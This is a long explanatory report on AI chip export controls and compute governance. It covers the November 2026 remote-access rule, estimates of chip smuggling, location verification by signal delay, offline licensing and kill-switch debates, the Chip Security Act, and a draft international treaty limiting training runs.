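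The best-known proposal for identity checks is Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). The checks would apply only above a compute threshold, which the government would adjust over time so that ordinary customers never noticed the scheme. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim argue that this would be more precise than a ban on chip sales. An exporter has no control over a chip after shipping it, whereas a provider can rent out a limited amount of computing and cut the customer off at any time. A government with good identity checks could therefore let more foreigners rent and refuse only the few it had reason to fear.

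The Commerce Department proposed something similar in a draft rule of January 2024. The rule would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, certify their procedures each year, and tell the government when a foreigner trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule when Biden left office, and Trump then revoked Biden's AI order, which was the basis for the requirement to report training runs.

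The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). The act would let BIS treat remote use of a controlled chip much like an export, but it had still not become law in December. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects that cloud companies will have to verify customers and document each transaction. The American Action Forum, in *AI Export Controls*, accepts that the act would probably hinder foreign adversaries but thinks it would also limit AI development in the United States. It could do so by driving away foreign companies, whose rental payments help fund American data centres.

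### The remote access rule of November 2026

BIS acted without waiting for Congress. Unusually, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

Under the old advice on cloud computing, which still applies, renting out computing power is not an export, so the rule controls the chips instead. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre it supplies will provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies or others from embargoed countries. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is. A data centre that rents to such customers may therefore be unable to obtain chips.

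"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so about 760 H100s are enough, or about 330 of the newer B200s. At normal efficiency, 760 H100s would take just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. The rule therefore stops Chinese companies from renting even clusters far smaller than they would need to train a leading model. The threshold for clusters in Biden's reporting order was about 130 times as high.

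Several provisions deal with obvious ways around the limit. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by putting 700 chips in each of ten linked buildings. The duty also applies if an owner later changes how it uses its chips, even if the owner took no part in the original sale. A foreign manufacturer cannot avoid the rules by building the chips into its own larger product. Suppliers and data centres must look into who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. Shops and social networks may still use the chips to recommend products and posts, an exemption that matters to companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

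Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments, which it must do every month according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). Microsoft can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exemption covers only this part of the rule, so Microsoft's supplier would still need a licence if Microsoft wanted to rent 1,000 of the H100s in that data centre to a Chinese company.

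The rule also tightens the checks foreign factories must make before shipping chips to designers in the affected countries, and it formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect, including the licence requirement for the five countries |
| 21 December 2026 | Last day for qualifying shipments that were already on their way |
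| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit must have a licence |

Reports disagree about who the last of these dates applies to. Morrison Foerster and Stan apply the 90 days to data centres with existing Chinese customers, and AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives the same deadline to "get a license or cut access". Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, applies it to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. Morrison Foerster's reading is safer because they cite the clause itself. A supplier who relied on Johnson's might ship chips to Singapore illegally, believing it still had three months to do so. The penalty for a data centre that misses the deadline is also vague, since the text mentions only "future export restrictions".

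Businesses reacted before the deadlines arrived. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relays reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries and that banks suspended loans for related data centres. The three write for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

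Export controls leave one large gap. A chip that never leaves the United States is not an export, and Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap. The gap may matter less than it seems to, because American authorities can inspect or shut down a data centre in Virginia far more easily than one in Johor, but a Chinese developer could finish a training run before they decided to act.

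### How many chips got through

American prosecutors have brought several smuggling cases. One, listed in Warren's letter, involved $160 million of H100s and H200s, and a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty. In the largest, announced in March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send restricted Nvidia servers to China. About $510 million of servers were bound for China, according to Warren's letter. The $2.5 billion often cited in news reports is the value of the servers that a Southeast Asian company allegedly bought under the scheme. The charges have not been proven in court.

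The inquiry into Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that Congress questioned Huang about, is at an earlier stage. Reuters dates the first public report to October 2025, when federal investigators were already examining whether the company had exported advanced chips. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. If they stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese customers rented them, much of that business could have been legal until November 2026.

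Court cases reveal only the smugglers who were caught, so researchers have looked for other evidence. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025, for the Center for a New American Security, that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle figure. Nanos and colleagues use trade statistics, in which China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. The gap arises largely because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was first sent. A server shipped from Taipei to Shanghai through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan, but not in Taiwan's figures as an export to China.

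The gap includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. To separate these from AI servers, the analysts divide the value of the shipments by the number of units. Servers recorded as coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price that only AI servers reach. The analysts find about $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips.

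They give a much higher total, saying that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. A large H100 cluster uses about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so this would be equivalent to around 1.2 million H100s, not far below what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The total is based partly on private sources, and nobody outside the firm can check it. Culper Research, a short-seller that profits if Nvidia's share price falls, went further and alleged that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 financial year, including sales to customers who operated through Southeast Asian intermediaries.

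Huang has said that there is no evidence of diversion, which is hard to reconcile with a guilty plea. Nvidia argues more carefully that a data centre built from smuggled parts gets no support or repairs and is a poor investment. That may be true, but people who pay a premium for smuggled servers evidently prefer them to the alternatives.

None of these estimates shows that the controls failed. Smuggled chips cost more and arrive late, and 220,000 a year is a small share of what Chinese companies would probably buy in an open market. The higher total would do more to weaken the case for the controls, because it would mean smuggling supplied a large part of the computing power they were supposed to withhold.

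### Whether denial slowed Chinese AI

No study can show how good Chinese AI would have been without the controls. The evidence is indirect, and both sides cite the same case. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model about as good as the leading American ones, and said it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s. With 37 billion parameters active per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Critics of the controls concluded that DeepSeek had become efficient because chips were scarce. Supporters answered that BIS had failed to restrict the H800 in 2022, and that this loophole had let DeepSeek train V3. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier that year that the company's problem was the chip ban and never money, which supports the second reading.

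Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. If the United States has 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 and China 10%, the fourfold annual growth rate would imply a longer lag, of about 17 months. Chinese developers may have made up the difference with better algorithms, by distilling American models, or by renting chips abroad, which the 10% does not include. A country can be much further behind in chips than in models. A seven-month lead is still worth having for anyone who expects AI to speed up its own development, but for those who expect slower progress, it is a small benefit from a policy that has cost American companies billions.

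The chip shortage hampers Chinese developers more in serving customers than in training models. A company with few chips can train an excellent model by putting them all into one run, but it cannot run that model for hundreds of millions of people. If the economic and military value of AI comes mainly from running many copies, the controls may harm China more than a comparison of the best models suggests.

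The controls probably did encourage China to make its own chips. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC using a 7-nanometre process, though the rules were meant to hold China at 14 to 16 nanometres. (The smaller the number, the more circuitry fits on a chip.) CSIS considers this the most dramatic sign that Washington had underestimated China's ability to work around the controls.

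Economists have found the same tendency in other industries. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Matteo Crosignani and colleagues studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in combined market value and did not readily find new customers elsewhere, while Chinese firms turned to domestic and other foreign sources.

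But substitution has been slow for AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and Huawei supplied only about 3% of the AI compute shipped worldwide in the last quarter. Huawei also relied on foreign manufacturing for some of its chips. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had unknowingly made more than two million pieces of Huawei's AI processors for a front company, enough for about a million finished chips. Foundry checks like those the November rule tightens are a response to that failure.

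### Objections from Nvidia and Beijing

In May 2025 Huang called the export controls a failure, saying they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from nearly 95% to 50% and given Chinese rivals the motive and the money to catch up. The underlying argument is that developers write software for a particular make of chip and are reluctant to switch. On this view, the world's AI runs on American technology as long as Chinese programmers use Nvidia. If they have to learn Huawei's system, Huawei will eventually be able to sell chips and software together in Africa and Latin America.

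The argument is serious, even though Nvidia has an obvious interest in it. The best reply is that China's government wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 (its main investment fund for chips dates from 2014) and would go on supporting Huawei however many chips Nvidia sold. Huawei also has enough customers but lacks the equipment to make more chips, above all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that ASML has never been allowed to sell to China. Controls on chip-making equipment are therefore easier to defend than controls on chips, because equipment sold to Huawei's suppliers lets them make chips for years, while chip sales at least take customers away from Huawei for a while.

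China objects on grounds of fairness as well as money. It challenged the 2022 rules at the World Trade Organization that December, accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security to protect its own lead. The United States replied that each state judges its own security and that a trade body cannot review that judgement. Any government, including China's, could make the same argument. Whether a state may restrict others' access to computing power without their agreement is a separate question from whether the restrictions work.

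Beijing has also tried to turn Chinese buyers away from American chips. In July 2025, just after Washington agreed to license the H20, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained hidden means of tracking it or shutting it down. Nvidia denied that it did. The question was a natural one because American legislators had proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, so for a time China was restricting imports of a chip that the United States was willing to sell.

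China also restricts exports. In 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which it suspended weeks later as part of a trade truce. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers overseas. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the ministry finalises the list, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

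The draft resembles the control on model weights in the Diffusion Rule, which Washington was about to repeal, but it is looser. It exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source releases. It would also restrict only the transfer of Chinese models, leaving foreigners free to use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A month later, the United States decided that renting out its chips was nearly as dangerous as selling them.

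## The case for location checks and off-switches in chips

Officials who grant an export licence have to guess what the buyer will do later. Once a server has reached Johor, in Malaysia, BIS has to rely on paperwork and the occasional visit. If it stops trusting those, it can restrict sales to all of Malaysia, which hurts honest companies as well as smugglers. Supporters of controls inside the chip want to give officials a narrower option. If officials could verify where chips were, they could allow sales to Malaysia freely and investigate only the buyers whose chips had gone missing. If chips also needed a licence to keep running, officials could act against one owner years after the sale without affecting others.

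Mobile phones already work partly in this way. Every phone has a unique number, and a network can refuse to connect one that has been reported stolen. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, makes this comparison. The comparison is slightly too favourable to chip controls, because a phone's owner asks for the block, whereas a government would block a chip against the wishes of whoever holds it.

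### How a chip proves where it is

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate AI chips, since the signals may not get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. Most proposals rely instead on the time a message takes to travel:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip and keeps the matching public key. The public key can check the chip's digital signature but cannot produce one.
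2. A "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back. The number is new each time, so nobody can reuse an old reply.
4. The server checks the signature, stops the clock and calculates how far away the chip could possibly be.

The calculation is simple:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

A signal covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends the number, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server, or within about 1,000 km if the message went by fibre. Any time the chip takes to sign the number makes it look further away than it is.

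The check is good at ruling places out, which Erich Grunewald of IAPS describes as its purpose in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Suppose the server is in Johor and the reply takes 10 milliseconds. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. Officials learn this without finding out which building the chip is in or what it is calculating.

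Real networks are slower and less direct. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 km to cover 7,500 km. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, which by the fibre formula puts the chip within 35,600 km. That range excludes nowhere on Earth, since no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart. After some trials with real network times, IAPS thought that if officials assumed signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, more than half of the chips that were where they should be might reply too slowly to be cleared.

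The remedy is to put servers closer to the chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) estimates that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the prices in the smuggling data, $12.5 million would buy about thirty AI servers.

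The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page, puts the accuracy of location checks at about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a figure of 20 miles at best from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Either is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but sites near a border are harder to distinguish. Gdańsk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian city of Kaliningrad, so a server in Gdańsk could rule out a chip being in Kaliningrad only if the chip's reply came back within two-thirds of a millisecond.

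An owner can cheat by slowing the chip's replies, but this makes the location estimate less precise, and officials can treat an imprecise estimate as a reason to investigate. A government with money and expertise could do more to evade the checks. IAPS expects them to deter ordinary companies and probably most front companies, but not a state that doesn't mind getting caught. It compares the checks to a spam filter, which is worth having even though some spam gets through.

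Location checks also cannot detect when smugglers divert a chip that has not yet been plugged in, because the chip cannot respond without power. Nor do they detect a Chinese company renting chips in Johor, because the chips are where they should be. The checks therefore help to enforce the controls on sales but do little for the new rule on remote access.

Avellar and Grunewald would use the signal checks continuously and send inspectors when something looked wrong, but inspectors can be fooled too. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers set up dummy servers with copied labels, and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. A cleverer check would be for officials to pick serial numbers at random and give the owner a day or two to deliver those chips to an American embassy or consulate. If a company had secretly sold 1,000 of its 10,000 chips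 and officials asked for 30, the chance that it still had all 30 would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The embassies and consulates would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

Location checks by signal delay are past the design stage. Researchers built a rough version for the H100, and Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software, which customers could choose to install, that could show which country a chip was in. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require its tool, Fleet Intelligence, for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The company said the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. The trade data suggest that smugglers moved about 220,000 chips in 2026 alone, more than twice that number.

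Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date, list of chips or penalty for refusing. It also relays a report that the signed identity checks work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. If so, the requirement would not affect the H100s and H200s already in use.

### Licences that run out

A location check only provides information. Enforcing a rule requires acting on that information, and some researchers would have the chip do this itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes geofencing, in which a chip works out its own location and limits its own operation in a forbidden area.

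"Offline licensing" does not depend on location at all. The chip stops after a set amount of work unless its owner supplies a new licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, turned earlier researchers' idea into a detailed design:

1. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware (the built-in software that controls it) has the manufacturer's signature and is not an outdated version.
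2. It looks for a licence, a small file that names this particular chip, states how much work it may do and carries the regulator's signature. The licence number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before.
3. If the licence is valid, the chip records its number, so that nobody can use it twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and asks for another licence.

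Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. An H100 typically runs at about 1.7 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last just under a week. The scheme is called "offline" because the chip needs no internet connection. The owner could request licences by email and load them by hand.

Under this design, a chip stops working unless the regulator renews its licence. Its owner therefore cannot easily evade the system by disconnecting the chip from the network, which would block a remote shutdown command. But the system is slow, because a company that received a licence on Monday could continue a dangerous training run until the weekend, or longer if it had saved up licences. Shorter licences would allow a quicker stop, but then an ordinary failure at the regulator's office would soon shut down chips whose owners had done nothing wrong.

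Offline licensing is still only a design, but Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, estimated in 2024 that a manufacturer could develop a first version in three months and deploy it within a year, followed by a more secure hardware version in two to four years. Nvidia's public documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features.

The security of an off-switch controlled by licences would depend on a few secret keys. Someone who stole the regulator's key could issue licences to anyone, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators. The manufacturer could also disable the restrictions by mistake. In 2021 Nvidia limited how well some of its gaming chips could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released software that removed the limit on one of them. Tampering with individual chips is also possible, though Petrie expects it to be expensive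 and hard to repeat across thousands of chips.

Chips that people already own are a bigger problem, because a smuggler has no reason to install an update that would turn them off. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. This would work on Microsoft but would have little effect on a buyer who never had either. Licensing would therefore mostly control future chips, and it would become more useful as today's chips wore out or became obsolete.

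### Networking limits and programmable rules

Another approach leaves every chip running but limits how many can work together, which would stop the largest projects while sparing ordinary customers. Each chip would exchange data at full speed only with an approved group. A group of a thousand H100s, for example, could serve many users, but at normal efficiency it would need almost eight years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

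Slowing the connections between chips has a poor record, since DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, whose connections had been slowed. Limiting how many chips can be connected would be stricter, but would become less effective as developers moved more of their compute into reinforcement learning, because much of that work involves running copies of a model that rarely need to communicate. IAPS mentions slower connections mainly as a mild penalty for chips whose location cannot be verified, which seems a more promising use.

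The most ambitious design is the "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or flexHEG. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a three-part study of it. The technical part, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), describes a secure "guarantee processor" that would sit beside the AI chip and monitor its work. In one version, this processor would control the data entering and leaving the chip, so it could block a job that breaks a rule. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both the processor and the chip.

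If a rule barred training runs from exceeding 10²⁶ operations without approval, the guarantee processor would keep a count, compare it with those on the other chips in the cluster, and stop the run at the limit. It could also sign a statement that the run had stayed below the limit, without revealing the model or the training data. Because the rules are software, regulators could change them later. Regulators writing an export ban in 2022 could not anticipate long reasoning or reinforcement learning, but a programmable chip could in principle receive a new rule for each.

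The study's general part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), concedes that many readers will find the idea excessive, that others will think it would take too long to build, and that one of these groups may be right. But even a small batch of such chips could be useful, because two countries could use them to test a model and both trust the result.

| Mechanism | What it would let a regulator do | Stage in December 2026 |
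|---|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay | Rule out that a chip is in a forbidden country | In use, and soon compulsory for some of Nvidia's customers |
| Geofencing | Make a chip limit itself in a forbidden place | Design |
| Offline licensing | Stop a chip by withholding its next licence | Design |
| Limits on group size | Prevent small clusters from combining into a large one | Design |
| Flexible guarantees | Enforce changeable rules on what chips compute | Design |

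### The Chip Security Act

Only location checks are close to becoming law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and four House members from both parties introduced a House version within a week. The bill would require location checks on advanced chips that already need export licences. It would also make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised version in March 2026.

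That version tells the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has been diverted, but lets it accept on-site audits, signal-based checks or certificates from American companies that control the chips. If the department decides that audits are enough, an exporter need not use signals. This flexibility suits secure data centres that have no outside network connection, but it could make the Act much weaker than its supporters hope.

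Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the committee's text with the 2025 original. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the clauses are there to read:

| Duty | Original deadline | Deadline in the March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | One year |
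| Government assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Requirement to use the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate, within two years of the assessment | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

If the bill became law in December 2026, stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2030. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, they would be 256 times as big by then. Rehman also objects that the bill describes audits as "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can borrow chips for the day, so the visits need to be unannounced. The bill allows but does not require Commerce to keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it.

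The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, recalls that Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, summarising an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

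Foster wants the bill to pass, so the recollection would be weak evidence on its own. But Nvidia had acknowledged in 2025 that it could build software to report a chip's location, and it made such software compulsory for some customers less than three weeks after Foster's interview. The industry can still reasonably doubt whether location checks will withstand a government determined to defeat them, but its claim that they may be infeasible no longer holds for basic location reporting.

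The bill's best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that Senator Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, on 3 December backed the chip bills for the first time. Scott was the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the text, so it was unclear which options and deadlines had survived.

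In the new year, Congressman Foster plans to propose that advanced chips need a licence to operate, which they would have to verify before they could connect. The proposal would extend Congress's efforts from finding chips to controlling whether they run.

### Kill switches and lost sales

Nvidia objected to such controls in August 2025, in a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." It argued that a hidden control is a weakness in every chip that has it, because hackers and hostile states will look for it. Its main example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the American government promoted in the 1990s. The government would have held keys to decrypt the messages, but dropped the plan after security experts and privacy campaigners protested.

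The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a location check is nothing like this, because the software is visible to the chip's owner, reads no data and cannot stop the chip. The group also quotes a clause in one version of the bill that bars reading it as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group calls this an explicit ban, but that overstates the clause, which would still leave manufacturers free to add a kill switch and Congress free to require one later. Foster's plan for operating licences makes this a practical concern.

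Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence announcement was a shift from its past opposition to tighter controls, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*. Nvidia can say that it has kept its promise, since the tool is software and does not turn anything off. But in 2025 it also defended software features on the ground that the user controls them, and that defence is harder to make for a tool that a Malaysian cloud company must run to remain a customer.

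The danger of an attacker seizing the switch depends on how the switch works. If a signed command turns chips off, a thief who steals the signing key can shut down every chip that obeys it, including those that run hospitals and banks. Offline licensing is safer, because a stolen key lets the thief evade the control by keeping chips running, but not shut them down. To cause a shutdown, an attacker would have to stop the regulator from issuing licences, and the regulator would have until the current ones expired to recover. Location software carries the least risk, though any new software can contain faults. Nvidia's objection is therefore strong against remote commands, weaker against licences and weak against location checks.

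China's government does not accept these distinctions. When its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20, it cited American experts who had supposedly "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and remotely shut down, according to a news report in Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. The regulator published no proof. But American researchers had been writing openly about adding such features, and IAPS lists remote lock-down as something regulators might do with location data. Even if the H20 has no such features, a Chinese buyer has reason to wonder whether the next chip will. Nvidia's assurances cannot settle the matter, because the buyer cannot easily check what is inside the chip.

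Trade groups fear that the suspicion will spread and that customers elsewhere will buy from Huawei. Supporters answer that sales will suffer more without a way to track chips, because Washington will go on restricting whole regions. A Malaysian company that cannot get a licence for Nvidia's chips, they argue, has more reason to try Huawei's than one that only has to run some software. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, also presents the Act as a practical solution.

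The reply is persuasive if governments relax their bans in exchange for the checks. So far they have mostly pursued bans and checks together. The defence package would combine the Chip Security Act with new limits on chip-making equipment and, Faisal reports, a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China. A better test of the argument would be to exempt Malaysian or Thai data centres that pass location checks from the November licence requirement.

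### A switch that no single state holds

Most of these designs leave the switch with the American government or an American company. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed an alternative in his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*. Large-scale AI hardware, but not home computers, would contain a secure chip that needed weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The hardware would stop working if any of them refused to sign.

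In Petrie's design, each licence is for one device, so a regulator can cut off one company but not its rival. Even if several regulators had to sign, they could agree to cut off a country they all disliked. Buterin's signatures would not be tied to particular chips, so they would work on every chip or on none. The signers could not stop Chinese laboratories without also stopping OpenAI, and anyone who voted for a pause would be subject to it too.

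This makes the system useless for export controls or for punishing a single offender. Buterin intended it for emergencies in which AI became dangerous faster than people could respond. It would cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. He would rely on legal liability first and use the switch only if liability was too weak. He presents it as part of a programme to favour defensive technology, although a worldwide pause does not obviously fit that aim.

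Requiring all three signatures protects against abuse but makes accidental shutdowns more likely. Suppose each body has a 1% chance of failing to sign in any given week because of, say, a cyberattack or a budget dispute. The hardware would then stop in about 3% of weeks, or once or twice a year. If any two signatures were enough, it would stop about once in 65 years. But two bodies could then keep the chips running over the third's objections, and a thief would need to steal only two keys.

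Buterin's switch would need nearly all chipmakers to build it, including Huawei, whereas a switch held by one state needs only that state's manufacturers. This is because chips without the secure module would keep working during a pause, and their owners would gain from everyone else's restraint. Governments that distrust each other's chips would have to agree on the design, inspect each other's factories and choose the three signers.

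## The case for limits agreed by treaty and verified

A government that restrains only its own AI developers lets foreign ones overtake them, while restricting only foreign developers gives them a reason to build their own chips. Supporters of a treaty want the United States and China to accept the same limits at the same time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American pause would hold back the most advanced AI by only about six months, until the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, they think a developer in a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that the limits must cover the whole world and that the United States and China must lead, because together they could get nearly every other country to join.

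In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a state may fall behind if it keeps to a limit while its rival cheats, so states may refuse any limit they cannot verify.

A treaty's value depends on how dangerous AI is. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like present methods. They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt lasting decades. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% will find most of their draft treaty disproportionate. But the verification methods do not depend on MIRI's view, and Baker and colleagues would use much the same ones to enforce milder rules, such as compulsory testing before a company releases a model.

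### The draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets limits on training runs and on how many chips anyone may hold without supervision.

| Limit | What applies above it |
|---|---|
| 10²² operations in a training run | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing |
| 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Ban |
| 10²⁴ operations in a training run | Ban |
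| 16 H100-equivalents in one place or on one fast network | The chips must be in a declared facility, under monitoring |

These limits are very low. The EU's threshold for extra duties is ten times as high as the ban, and California's threshold for filing a report is a hundred times as high. DeepSeek's V3 used more than three times the permitted amount. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ operations. Anyone can download many of them, so Scher and colleagues limit only further training and don't try to recall existing models. They chose low numbers because nobody can tell in advance how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because better algorithms will have made models of any given size more capable by the time a treaty takes effect.

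The limit of 16 chips goes with the limits on training. An H100 does at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at half their peak speed do:

16 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ = 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

At that rate, someone with 16 unmonitored chips could reach 10²² operations, the level at which a run needs approval, in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach 10²⁴, the level at which runs are forbidden. Scher and colleagues give half these times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume the faster 8-bit arithmetic. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

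Owners of larger clusters would have 120 days to declare them. A big data centre could stay in place under private ownership, but a company with a few dozen chips might have to move them to a monitored building and use them remotely. Chip factories would have to account for every new AI chip until it reached a monitored building, or stop making AI chips.

Limits on hardware alone would not stay effective for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would fit under the ban in about two years, and in a little over six years 16 unmonitored chips could train it in two weeks. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the network design behind most language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own.

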